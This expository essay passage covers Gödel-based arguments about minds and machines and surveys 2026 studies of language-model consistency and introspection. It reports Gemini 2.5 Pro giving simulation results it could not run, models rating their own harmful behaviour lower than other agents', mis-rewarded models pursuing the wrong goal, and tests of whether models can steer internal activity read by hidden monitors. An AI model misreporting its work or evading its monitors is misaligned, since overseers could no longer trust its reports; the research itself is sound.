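- Each answer depends only on the machine's program, and he works it out mechanically.
- He has an answer for every consistent machine. For an inconsistent machine, he may say anything or nothing.
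- His answer to a consistent machine is a statement of arithmetic that this machine doesn't prove. It doesn't even have to be true.

Suppose that for every consistent machine, Lucas has an answer the machine doesn't list, and that some machine could list all his answers. Then his answers contradict one another. If they were consistent, the machine listing them would be too, and he would need an answer that wasn't on its list, which already contains all of them. The proof is close to Cheng's argument that no program can pick out the consistent systems.

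Nobody would live long enough to give all these answers, so Lucas might never contradict himself aloud, but his method still commits him to a contradiction. He could avoid it by saying only that each machine's Gödel sentence is true *if* the machine is consistent. Those answers would all be correct, but machines can give them too.

Penrose wants to answer only sound machines, not all consistent ones. Krajewski's proof then shows that at least one answer must be false, although the answers may no longer contradict one another.

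Someone who believes that people aren't machines may object to the first condition and ask why Lucas should have to answer mechanically. Krajewski replies that Gödel's method for constructing the sentence is mechanical, and that anyone who relies on a non-mechanical insight is assuming what the argument was meant to prove. People might still have such an insight, since the theorem shows only that Lucas's game can't reveal it.

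Lucas joked that women and politicians were certainly inconsistent. Krajewski observes that, by his own theorem, at least the philosophers who use Gödel to prove their superiority over machines are inconsistent too.

### Gödel's either-or

Gödel himself believed that the mind is not a machine, but he didn't think his theorem proved it. In a 1951 lecture he concluded only that either the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine", or there are problems about whole-number equations that people can't solve by any proof they could conceive.

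Suppose a machine could produce exactly the mathematics that people can prove, and that all of it is true. The machine's Gödel sentence is then also true, and can be expressed as the claim that a certain equation has no whole-number solutions. The machine can't prove this claim, so people can't either, and the equation is one of Gödel's unsolvable problems. If no such machine exists, the mind surpasses every machine. Both halves of the conclusion could be true, since people might surpass every machine and still be unable to solve some problems.

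Gödel concluded that either human mathematicians outdo any machine or some mathematical problems are beyond human reason. This assumes that human mathematics is sound, which Gödel was confident of but Putnam would not have granted. Gödel rejected the second possibility because he was convinced, without proof, that human reason can solve every mathematical problem. In 1972 he told the logician Hao Wang that a machine equivalent to mathematical intuition might exist, and that people might even discover it by observation, but that they could never prove it was equivalent or that all its results were correct. More recently, Peter Koellner proved Gödel's either-or claim in a formal theory of knowledge and showed that precise versions of Lucas's and Penrose's arguments fail in that theory.

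Gödel's theorem does imply that if a consistent machine captures everything a person can prove, that person can't prove the machine consistent. McCullough describes this as a trade-off between understanding and certainty. To the extent that people understand their own reasoning well enough to formalise it, they can't be certain that it is sound. A machine that reasons about itself faces the same trade-off, so the trade-off gives people no advantage over machines.

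### After the Riemann hypothesis

The machine proofs of 2026 don't refute Lucas's argument, which concerns one sentence for each machine, its Gödel sentence. He had already granted that machines might outdo people at almost everything else. Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis uses Lean's standard axioms but doesn't prove them consistent. A machine could solve every famous problem in mathematics and still be unable to prove its own Gödel sentence.

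Mathematical discoveries by computers undermine a broader view that often went with the argument from Gödel's theorems. In a popular 1958 book about Gödel's proof, Ernest Nagel and James Newman wrote that the brain seems to have rules of operation far more powerful than those of the machines then conceivable. That would be hard to defend today as a claim about mathematical discovery. A person guided part of the work on the Riemann hypothesis, but a Claude model found the core of a faster method for 3-SAT with no human input. Penrose could reply that a computer can find particular proofs without having the understanding he attributes to mathematicians. But if computers can make discoveries like these, such discoveries are no longer good evidence that mathematicians rely on something no computer has.

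These proofs also fit Turing's view better than Penrose's. A separate program checked the result, so nobody had to show that Claude was infallible. Mathematicians accept the proof because of that check, not because they have seen the truth of every line for themselves.

Lucas wrote that if a machine became complicated enough to do intelligent things that nobody had programmed into it, it would begin to have a mind of its own, and he would no longer call it a machine. Claude's proofs seem to be intelligent things of this kind. But Lucas also says that something is a machine if the operation of the whole follows from the operation of its parts. Claude runs on ordinary computers, so by that test a machine has proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for more than a century.

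## How consistent are language models, and what makes them more so?

Language models can now prove famous theorems, but some still reject both a statement and its negation. How consistent a model looks depends on which kind of consistency researchers test and on whether its earlier answers are in its context.

### Many authors, one model

Language models learn to predict text written by people who disagree with each other. Suppose everything written about the Maritime Museum comes from a guide, who says it opens on Mondays, and a blogger, who says it doesn't. The guide wrote 80% of the formal passages and the blogger 80% of the chatty ones. A model that predicts this text perfectly will give "open" a probability of 80% after a formal question about Mondays and 20% after a chatty one.

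Both authors are consistent, and so is the model as long as the style stays the same. But a bookmaker could ask casually and buy a ticket on "open" from the model for €0.20, then ask formally and sell it back for €0.80, making €0.60 whether or not the museum opens. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* proves that the sure profit in such a case equals the correlation between style and author, which is 0.6 here. More text wouldn't help, because the model already predicts perfectly.

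A visitor's tone is not evidence about opening hours, so a good adviser should ignore it when answering a question about them. A good predictor of text should take tone into account, though, because style is evidence about who is writing.

Later training makes up for some of this. In experiments from the same paper, Qwen2.5-7B, a small chat model, gave almost perfectly coherent answers about capital cities. But when it was asked which of two mountains is higher or which of two rivers is longer, a bettor could typically use its answers to reworded and negated questions to make a sure profit of 43 to 48 cents per euro staked. The maximum for such a pair of bets is 50 cents. The model seems to be least consistent about facts it doesn't know well.

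### Forecasts that don't add up

The simplest test of coherence is to ask about a statement and its denial. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, used short texts to which exactly one of three labels applied. For example, one sentence may follow from another, contradict it, or do neither. They asked Qwen3.8-27B whether a given label was right and, separately, whether it was not right. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, the model leaned towards "no" both times in 196 of 480 pairs.

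These leanings come from the probabilities the model gives to "yes" and "no" as its first word. For a label and its denial, the two "yes" probabilities should add up to 100%, but their total averaged 74%. When Li and colleagues had the model write down its probabilities instead, the average total was 105%. The two methods err in opposite directions on the same questions, so it is hard to say which, if either, measures what the model believes.

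Jev, a commercial model that the company TypeSafe built to return probabilities, did better. Its totals differed from 100% by an average of 6 points, compared with 29 points for Qwen's first words and 12 for Qwen's written probabilities. But Jev's probabilities for the three labels, which should also total 100%, totaled 114% on average.

Probabilities have to respect many relations besides the one between a statement and its denial. In *Dutch Books for Language Models* (September 2026), Andrews and Sarkar tested all the relations within a set of forecasts at once. They showed 15 models the last 60 daily returns of a stock and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall in a given range. They asked each question in a separate session so that no model could see its other answers. A program then searched for the combination of bets with the largest sure profit. De Finetti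 had shown that coherent forecasts allow no sure profit.

In one of the worse cases, the bets looked like this (the ranges are in units of the stock's usual daily variation):

| Range of the return | Model's probability | Bettor |
|---|---|---|
| −1 to 0 | 0.4000 | buys a third of a ticket |
| 0 to 1 | 0.3833 | buys a third of a ticket |
| −1 to 1 | 0.8167 | sells a third of a ticket |

The first two ranges together make up the third, so whatever the bettor wins on the tickets she bought, she pays out on the one she sold. She paid (0.4000 + 0.3833) ÷ 3 = 0.2611 and received 0.8167 ÷ 3 = 0.2722, so she keeps 0.0111. Her three trades, each for a third of a ticket, add up to one ticket, so this is her profit per unit staked. It is also the forecasts' distance from coherence. Raising each of the first two probabilities by 0.0111 and lowering the third by the same amount would make them coherent,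 and no smaller correction would.

The models produced 365,100 forecasts in total. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B made 345,500 of them, and each of the other 14 models made 1,400. The average sure profit against GPT-OSS-120B was 0.002 per unit staked, and against Mistral Small 3.2 it was 0.199, about a hundred times as much. The accuracy of the forecasts varied far less, with average squared errors between 0.197 and 0.216. (Answering 50% every time would give 0.25.)

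The models rank in nearly the same order by incoherence as by error, with a correlation of 0.91. The ranking by error is less certain, however, because most differences in accuracy were too small to distinguish from chance. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 differed clearly in coherence but only 32 in accuracy. Some models may also have seen the actual stock prices in training, which could have improved their accuracy.

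Andrews and Sarkar then added irrelevant notes to the questions for GPT-OSS-120B. Its forecasts became less coherent when the person asking mentioned having had coffee that morning or having a phone battery at 70%. The largest increases in incoherence, up to about tenfold, came when the person expressed optimism or said they knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of "around 70%". The gut-feeling remark accompanied every question. If a model moves towards 70% for both an event and its opposite, the two forecasts will add up to more than 100%.

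Adding a relevant news headline about the company also made the forecasts less coherent. 95% of GPT-OSS-120B's answers were identical in all five runs, so random variation wasn't the main problem.

### One belief behind many choices

A model with incoherent forecasts can still make consistent choices about a single event. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked nine models 16 questions about each of several hundred cases. For a patient who might have chronic kidney disease, for instance, they asked each model to estimate a probability, make a decision about testing, and accept or reject certain bets. They then inferred a single degree of belief for each case from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest.

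This worked well for the most capable models. The inferred belief usually put two cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It worked much less well for weaker models.

Some of the questions described the same decision in different words. A model could be told to recommend testing if the probability of disease is above one third, or that missing a sick patient is twice as bad as testing a healthy one, or that it gains two points for testing a sick patient and loses one for testing a healthy one. All three versions set the same threshold. Weaker models often required a higher probability when the decision looked like a bet, but this difference mostly disappeared in the strongest models, such as GPT-5.6 Terra.

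This result is compatible with the stock forecasts. Smolin and Wilder asked many questions about one event, while Andrews and Sarkar compared forecasts of different events. Maria could make sensible choices using her 70% for rain, and others using her 50% for dry weather, without noticing that the two add up to more than 100%.

A model's belief can also change from one run to the next. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write out their reasoning about a case several times, then asked for several probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the probabilities came from differences between the pieces of reasoning.

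### The same question again

*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, July 2026) tested 13 older models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, on reworded factual and mathematical questions, with random variation switched off. Rewording usually changed a model's overall accuracy by less than five percentage points. But for up to 23% of the questions, the grade for the original wording differed from the most common grade across all the wordings. In the worst cases, nearly half of the sets of rewordings contained conflicting grades.

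These changes don't show up in accuracy because gains and losses cancel. On a test of common misconceptions, the small model Qwen3-1.7B scored 16.9% whether it was graded on the original wording or on the majority of wordings, yet its grade differed between the two on 23% of the questions. Stronger models' grades changed less often. GPT-4.1's grade changed on only 3% of a set of school mathematics problems, although 15% of the problems produced at least one conflict.

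The grades for the factual questions included "not attempted", so some of the changes were between answering and declining to answer, as with many of the fingerprint examiners. A few rewordings may also have changed the question's meaning slightly. People who checked a sample agreed that the two versions meant the same thing in 92% to 98% of cases.

The best current models still have this problem to a lesser degree. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) describes 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs in a picture have no rising steam. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. But when a model had to answer all four variants correctly four times each, the average fell to 86%, and the best of the 18 reached 92%.

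If each of those 16 answers had an independent 97% chance of being right, a model would get them all right only 61% of the time (0.97 to the power of 16). The actual figure was 86%, so the errors must cluster on particular questions. Pictures accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The exam doesn't measure how reliable models are on ordinary questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong.

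A model can also be unstable without answering any question two different ways. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (March 2026), Luo, Xu and colleagues had models secretly choose one of ten numbers and answer another model's yes-or-no questions about it. After every answer, they asked the model, in a copy of the conversation, which number it had chosen. GPT-4o's number changed in 43% of turns, DeepSeek-v3.1's in 38%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's in every turn.

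GPT-4o's answers never openly contradicted each other, so its opponent wouldn't have noticed a problem. A person who plays this game remembers the number, whereas a model works from the conversation so far. If the number isn't written there, the model may settle on any number that fits the answers it has given. The models kept to their choice only when the researchers put it in the conversation. These models are all more than a year old, and newer ones may do better, particularly if they can keep private notes.

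A language model can be equally sure of two beliefs even if one is less stable. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) give the example of a model that is equally sure that Paris is in France and that Oslo is in Norway. If it also finds it plausible that Oslo is in Sweden, its belief about Oslo is more fragile. To measure a belief's stability, they take every other claim the model doesn't reject, suppose each one true in turn, and count how often the model keeps the belief.

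Researchers trained a separate program to recognise from a model's internal states whether it treats a claim as true, false or neither. Across 12 models, the average belief about where cities are survived about 88% of the other claims, compared with 71% for beliefs about medicines. When the researchers then challenged the models' beliefs in conversation, less stable beliefs changed more on average than stable ones that had started out equally strong, in 83% of model and subject combinations.

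The probabilities that the program found inside the models were also close to coherent. Adjustments of only 2 to 6 percentage points would typically make them fully coherent. But Dies and colleagues trained the program with labels that follow a logic of conditional statements, so some of this coherence may come from the program rather than the models.

### How much of the error is noise?

Suppose the museum owns 100 model ships, and two chatbots estimate the number. The small chatbot is equally likely to say 104 or 112, and the large one is equally likely to say 99 or 105. Each chatbot's average squared error has two parts. The *squared bias* measures how far its average answer is from the truth, and the *variance* measures how much its answers scatter around that average.

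| | Small chatbot | Large chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer | 108 | 102 |
| Squared bias | 64 | 4 |
| Variance | 16 | 9 |
| Total error | 80 | 13 |
| Variance as a share of the error | 20% | 69% |

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) call this share *error-incoherence* in *The Hot Mess of AI*. The large chatbot is less biased, its answers scatter less, and its total error is much smaller. Its error-incoherence is higher, though, because its bias fell faster than its variance. A high share therefore means that a model's remaining mistakes are mostly inconsistent ones, not that the model is unreliable.

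In January 2026, Hägele and colleagues measured this share for Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and a family of Qwen3 models. They usually asked each question at least 30 times. The tasks included science questions and programming problems. On all of them, errors were more incoherent when the models reasoned for longer or took more actions.

Hard questions take more reasoning, so difficulty alone could explain this. The researchers therefore also compared long and short answers to the same question. The longer answers were about as accurate, but their errors were considerably more incoherent. Yet when the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for all but one. Longer reasoning may be partly a symptom of a model going off track, and more room to reason may also give it more chances to catch its mistakes.

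The effect of model size depended on the task. Larger Qwen3 models, up to 32 billion parameters, made fewer errors on both easy and hard questions. Their error-incoherence fell on the easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest, although the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. In a simpler experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained models to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. As model size increased, the models' accuracy in aiming for that point improved faster than their ability to stay on course.

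Based on these results, they expect the failures of advanced AI to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But they add that if developers reward the wrong thing in training, a capable model may learn to pursue it consistently, and then most of its error would be bias.

### Letting the model see its other answers

Much of the incoherence in these studies arises between separate conversations. When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B all 14 questions about a stock's next day in one request, its incoherence almost disappeared. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) reports a similar result for questions about politics, technology and other future events. In separate chats, a bettor could nearly always exploit three models in more than half of the test scenarios. In a single chat, the share of exploitable scenarios fell to 10% for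 Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one out of 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

Each visitor to a museum has a separate chat with its chatbot, so the chatbot can't access the answers it gave other visitors. Filbry and colleagues suggest that AI systems for scientific research keep a written list of their beliefs and carry it from one conversation to the next. Such a list would also work for the museum's chatbot, although it would make the answers agree without necessarily making them more accurate.

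### Taking a vote

Another remedy is to ask the same question several times and take the majority answer. If each answer to a yes-or-no question is right with probability p, independently of the others, the majority of five is right with probability

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

The three terms are the chances that exactly three, four or five answers are right. A model that is right 70% of the time improves to 84%. If it is right only 30% of the time, however, it drops to 16%, because the majority is now usually wrong. Voting makes the more common answer win more often, whether or not that answer is true. (With more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than half of the votes if the wrong votes are divided.)

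Hägele and colleagues averaged o4-mini's probabilities over several attempts at science questions, a method similar to voting. As theory predicts, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of attempts, and the bias stayed the same. Averaging more attempts therefore reduces noise but doesn't correct a mistake that the model makes every time.

This is also why voting doesn't guarantee an improvement from an average accuracy of 70% to 84%. The model might always be right on 70% of the questions and always wrong on the rest, in which case voting changes nothing. GPT-OSS-120B's stock forecasts were close to this extreme. Most of its answers never varied, and averaging five of them made the forecasts only slightly more coherent.

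Voting across different wordings did little better in the July study. For most of the models and tests, the majority answer was no more accurate than the answer to the original question. Faghih and colleagues also had models write their own rewordings before answering, and report that six of the seven then answered more questions correctly. But several of those models also declined to answer less often. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9% to 12%, and its wrong answers from 40% to 68%.

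Voting is also impractical when a model acts instead of answering. A program can compare five drafts of an email before sending one, but it can't send all five and then take back four.

### Training against a bookmaker

*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* tested its proposed training method on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model. During training, a program acted as a bookmaker and calculated the guaranteed profit it could make from the model's answers. The training penalised the model for that profit and rewarded it for answering factual questions correctly.

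The penalty made the model much more coherent, but in two of the four runs it also made the model less accurate. Because the bookmaker bets only on contradictions, the model could avoid the penalty by giving every statement a probability of 50%, or by giving extreme probabilities that agreed with each other but had little to do with the facts.

A second experiment therefore added a penalty for squared error on statements whose truth was known. Without the bookmaker, the model's probabilities for a statement and its denial typically added up to a total 56 points away from 100%. With the bookmaker and the new penalty, the gap was 0.3 points. The model trained this way got 85% of new factual questions right, compared with 83% for the model without the bookmaker. Eight of the ten runs met the target for stability.

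The new penalty accounts for part of the improvement. Without the bookmaker, it reduced the gap between a statement and its denial from 56 points to 24, but it did not reduce the differences between wordings. The bookmaker reduced the sure profit available from those differences by about two-thirds.

The method was less reliable with a model of 7 billion parameters. The model became coherent about denials, but one of the four runs got only 51% of the factual questions right, which is close to chance. The larger model had also looked quite coherent before this training, partly because it gave most statements a probability near 0% or 100%, and such extreme answers can easily pass a test of coherence even when they are wrong.

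Training for one kind of consistency doesn't necessarily produce another. Luo and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-14B to keep its secret number by penalising changes in the probabilities it gave to the ten options. This reduced how often the number changed from 37% of turns to 14%, but the model still contradicted itself openly in every game. Training it instead on example games without contradictions cut the share of games with open contradictions to 14%, but the number still changed in 32% of turns.

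### A checker outside the model

Language models can do some tasks better by running code. In one of Filbry and colleagues' experiments, models had to revise the probabilities of eight invented types of protein as laboratory results came in. In the hardest version, the right probabilities could only be estimated by simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for a simulation but reported results even though it couldn't run one. When the researchers let it run code, it wrote a working simulation and did about as well as an ideal reasoner.

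In that experiment, the model still decided what to calculate and whether to accept the result. A proof checker such as Lean makes the second decision instead. The model can contradict itself in its drafts, but the checker rejects any proof with an invalid step, regardless of the model's confidence.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge and Claude produced in November 2026 shows how much this can achieve. It has 17 million lines, and reading one line per second without sleeping would take more than six months. A shorter version, posted five days later, has 76,000 lines and would take 21 hours to read at the same rate. Because Lean checked the proof, nobody needs to read every line.

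Mathematicians still have to trust Lean's axioms and the program that applies them. Because of Gödel's second theorem, Lean can't establish that its own axioms are consistent, so it guarantees only that the proof is as consistent as they are. But this is a great improvement, because three standard axioms are much easier to examine than 17 million lines, and thousands of other Lean proofs rely on the same three.

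A checker also doesn't verify that a formal statement is the one people want to prove. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes how mathematicians added a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis to Mathlib, Lean's main library, the year before the proof appeared. A statement people wrote in advance is easier to trust than one a model writes together with its proof, because nobody could have adjusted it to make the proof work.

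Projects now divide the work this way from the start. According to Lean's website, people set the direction for Tau Ceti, a library of mathematics, while AI systems write and review the proofs and Lean checks them. Amazon's cloud business also uses Lean to verify Cedar, a system that controls who may access what.

Most answers to the questions people ask a chatbot can't be formally proved, but a simple program can still check some of them. A museum's program could compare every chatbot answer about opening hours with an official list and block any that disagree. All visitors would then get the same answer, but it would be wrong if the list was out of date.

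## Do language models reflect better than they stay consistent?

If Minsky was right that self-reference is easy and consistency is hard, language models should be better at reflecting on themselves than at staying consistent. Almost any chatbot can easily refer to itself and write a page about how it works, which are two of the four abilities that people call self-reference. It is much less clear whether models use facts about themselves to guide their reasoning, and whether their descriptions of themselves are true. A museum can check its chatbot's answers about opening hours against an official list, but it has no such list for the chatbot's remarks about itself, for example that it is unsure of a date or would never invent a tram timetable.

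### Describing AI in general

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how 12 models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, behaved in nine tests, and asked the models to predict the results. In one test, a user objected to correct answers in various academic subjects, and each model predicted how often it would give in on each subject. When the models saw only a description of the situation, their predictions had an average correlation of 0.04 with their behaviour. When they saw the exact questions, the average correlation rose to 0.24.

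However, a model's answers predicted its behaviour just as well when the same question was about "capable AI agents in general" (0.28). Other models' predictions about themselves matched its behaviour even better (0.35). A chatbot that writes "I would stick to my answer" is therefore mostly describing how AI assistants behave. The models also flattered themselves to some extent, predicting rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. The largest models were no better than small ones at identifying their own tendencies.

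When all models behave alike, there is little distinctive about any one model for it to predict. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4% of the reliable variation in academic ability was specific to one model. The models differed far more in two tests of whether an AI agent obeys a policy. On these tests, models that had seen the questions predicted their own behavior slightly better than that of AI agents in general, but the correlations were only 0.11 and 0.22.

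### Guessing one's own next word

Another way to test self-knowledge is to compare a model with a second one that has studied it closely. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, asked models about answers they hadn't given yet. For example, a model might be asked for the second letter of the next word it would write after "Near the summits of Mount". If it would write "Fuji", the right answer is "u".

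The researchers trained Llama 70B on thousands of such questions about itself, and trained GPT-4o, a stronger model, on the same facts about Llama. On new tasks, Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's 31.8% of the time. When the two swapped roles, GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o. Each model seems to have used information about itself that the other model couldn't get from the training examples.

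This ability was narrow. Without the training, GPT-4o scored only 32.6%, little better than always giving the most common answer. Even trained models couldn't predict longer answers, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. GPT-4o was also slightly better than Llama at predicting whether Llama would change its answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" (76.5% against 74.5%).

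Binder and colleagues suspect that a model succeeds by internally working out its next word and then reading off the letter. Maria could similarly predict her order at the museum café by imagining the menu, which would show her what she would choose but not why.

Llama and GPT-4o differ in many ways, so Llama may have had an advantage because no other model resembles it closely. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, controlled for this by including near-twins, such as versions of one model trained from different random starting points. They tested 21 models on pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. For each pair, they calculated which sentence a model was more likely to produce, then asked the model which was better. If a model could consult its own probabilities, its answers should fit them better than its twin's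 probabilities. They didn't, and a second experiment on predicting words gave the same result.

Most models usually picked the grammatical sentence by either method, but agreement between the two methods was only about 0.25, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The models' answers about language were therefore inconsistent with how they used it. The study covered only open models with no training in self-prediction, so it doesn't refute the earlier result. It does make resemblance a serious alternative explanation.

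### Planting a thought

Predictions about behaviour don't show whether a model can notice what is happening inside it. To test this, Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, used *concept injection*, in which a researcher changes a model's internal activity and asks whether it notices. It works like this:

1. The researcher records the numbers inside the model after a request such as "Tell me about bread", and subtracts the average for other words. The result is a pattern that represents bread.
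2. The researcher tells the model that it may receive an injected "thought" and asks whether it detects one.
3. On some trials, the researcher adds the pattern to the model's internal numbers while it answers. On others, nothing is added.

A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before writing the word, and then identified it correctly. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time with the best settings. When Lindsey injected nothing, none of the publicly released Claude models reported an injected thought in 100 trials. Models trained only to predict text often did, and they showed no ability to detect injections overall.

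In one failed trial, Lindsey injected the concept "ocean" into a model, which denied detecting a thought and added that the ocean remained calm. Stronger injections could make a model write only about the concept or produce gibberish.

Lindsey requires an introspective report to be accurate and to depend on the state it describes. The model must not be able to infer the answer from its own earlier output. It must also represent the state as its own, instead of merely becoming more likely to say a word such as "bread". The experiments support the first three conditions well, but Lindsey has only indirect evidence for the last.

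Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles the one in which people defended photographs they hadn't chosen. Lindsey put the irrelevant word "bread" into Opus 4.1's side of a conversation and asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model called it an accident. But when Lindsey also injected the pattern for bread into the model's activity before the word appeared, the model accepted the word as intended. Its answer apparently drew on its earlier internal activity as well as the text. This is some of the best evidence that a model can use information about itself to guide what it does next.

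### Noticing without knowing what

A model might detect an injection without recognising the concept. In March 2026, Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, measured the two abilities separately by injecting 821 concepts into two large open models. These were the highest rates at any layer (a layer is one stage of a model's processing):

| | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
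|---|---|---|
| Reported an injection | 53.9% | 31.7% |
| Named the right concept | 13.9% | 12.9% |
| False alarms without an injection | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |

When Qwen named a wrong concept, it chose "apple" 74.8% of the time. If the model had partly recognised the concepts, its wrong guesses should have been related to them. Lederman and Mahowald also stopped the injection just before the model began its reply. The model still detected injections about as often, but at later layers it mentioned the right concept much less. This suggests that many correct answers came from the continuing injection pushing the model towards the word.

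Some of the apparent detection also came from a tendency to say yes to odd questions. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to report an injection into another model as into itself. With one of the better settings, it said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injections into itself more often than this, so the tendency doesn't explain all of the apparent detection.

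*Latent Introspection* (2026) suggests that models have some access to the content of an injection. According to Lederman and Mahowald, the evidence is that an injection leaves a trace that distinguishes the injected concept from others on a list. They reply that such a trace could influence later words without the model recognising it.

### Inside or outside?

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, May 2026) challenges two kinds of experiment. In the first kind, researchers sort sentences into groups according to a model's internal numbers, show the model some examples, and ask it to sort new ones. Success may not show that the model can read its own states, because the groups may also correspond to something in the text. One study used sentences such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried", and its groups largely reflected whether the behaviour was wrong, which anyone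 can judge by reading the sentence.

When Singh and colleagues created new groups that still depended on the model's internal numbers but no longer had an obvious meaning, accuracy fell almost to the level of always choosing the larger group. In another study, models had to classify how strongly they held a belief, such as "Paris is the capital of France," after reading that the capital was Rome. A simple program that saw only the words "France" and "Rome" did at least as well as the models.

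The second kind of experiment is concept injection, which changes the model's internal state but not the text, so the model can't find the answer by reading. Singh and colleagues objected that an injection also makes the model's state unusual, and the model may detect only that. So they added trials that changed the text instead, by telling the model that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B could tell injections from ordinary trials, but they also labelled many obsession trials as injections. When the models could choose "the text was manipulated" as a third answer, Llama did little better than chance, and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

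These results weaken the claim that models recognise tampering with their internal activity. The models may still detect something about themselves, even if they respond the same way to other causes. Singh and colleagues accept that a genuine monitor might not identify where a disturbance came from. They couldn't test the Claude models that Lindsey used, since only Anthropic can inject concepts into them.

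Their deeper objection would apply even to a model that passed every trial. A program could print "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number got too large, without representing its own processing in any richer sense. Singh and colleagues compare this distinction to the one between ordinary programs and reflective ones, such as those in Smith's 3-Lisp. Researchers must look inside a model to find out which kind of process it has. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) begins to do this by identifying components that influence whether a model reports an injection and where it locates the injection.

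In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (November 2026), Rubin, Timmel and colleagues showed how little a model may need to pass such a test. They gave the open model OLMo 3 32B nine sentences, altered its internal activity during one of them, and asked it which one. It was right 89.6% of the time, compared with 11.1% for guessing. But a simple classifier that read the model's internal numbers was right 99.1% of the time. Even when the model was untrained and its connections were random, a classifier could find the altered sentence 37.2% of the time. An injection like this therefore leaves an obvious trace, and a model that can report it may be unable to report anything subtler.

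The same study shows that a low score can be misleading. When the researchers altered activity at a later layer, the model's accuracy dropped from 89.6% to 37.7%.

### A score with no explanation

If models could monitor their internal activity well, they might also learn to control it. Neuroscientists test this kind of control in people by showing them a circle that grows or shrinks with their brain activity. People can learn to make the circle bigger without knowing what its size represents.

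*In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, September 2026) describes a similar test of four open models. Each model had to repeat one sentence for 50 turns and received a score from 0 to 100 after each turn. A hidden program calculated the score from the model's internal activity, for example by estimating how positively the model represented the sentence. Because the words had to stay the same, the model could reliably raise its score only by changing that activity.

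Aoki and colleagues compared sessions that rewarded opposite internal states, such as positive and negative. The difference was statistically significant in the expected direction in 45 of 120 comparisons, but always small. More than half of the significant results came from a single dataset, and in one of the main experiments the models' states became more positive even when the scores were random. The researchers conclude that the models didn't show reliable control, though failing this test doesn't prove that a model lacks the ability.

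Lindsey had obtained a more positive result by telling models to think about aquariums while writing an unrelated sentence. The models' internal pattern for aquariums was stronger than when they were told *not* to think about them. But the instruction named the target, so the models didn't have to discover anything about their internal activity.

### "People misreport themselves too"

Some people defend models on the grounds that humans also describe their own thinking inaccurately. Shoppers, for example, denied that the position of a pair of stockings had influenced their choice. It therefore seems unfair to require perfect self-reports from a machine before granting that it reasons or has beliefs.

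In *The “humans are imperfect reporters too” defense*, a May 2026 post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, Jessica rejected this argument on the grounds that similar mistakes don't show that similar processes produced them. She also argued that people learn what words such as "reasoning" mean partly from experience, because they can feel the difference between really thinking about something and going through the motions. A commenter objected that this feeling might be a by-product that doesn't help produce what people say. Jessica told another commenter that she wasn't asking people to stop using such words for machines.

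Her first point is right. The defence still works against a critic who thinks misreports alone prove that models can't introspect, but it provides no evidence that they do. Lederman and Mahowald see a resemblance between their models and Nisbett and Wilson's account of people, in which a real signal that something has happened comes with an invented explanation. This too is mainly a resemblance between outputs, so it needs supporting evidence about the processes that produce them.

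Jessica's second point matters less for these experiments, which ask whether reports depend on internal states and not whether the model feels anything.

### What a report can match

An accurate self-report needs something stable to describe, but that can be an overall tendency even if individual answers vary. Suppose a museum's chatbot recommends the model ships to 60% of visitors and the old maps to the rest, at random. Its best strategy for predicting its next recommendation is to say "the ships" every time, which would be right only 60% of the time. But it could still correctly report that it recommends the ships to 60% of visitors. On one task, Binder and colleagues' training reduced the average gap between Llama's predicted and actual frequencies from 23.0 points to 8.7.

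Accurate self-knowledge doesn't require logical consistency. Maria could truthfully report that she believes all museums in town close on Mondays, and that she believes one of them will be open on Monday. Her two reports are consistent because both are true, even though the beliefs they describe contradict each other. Hearing both reports together might help her find her mistake.

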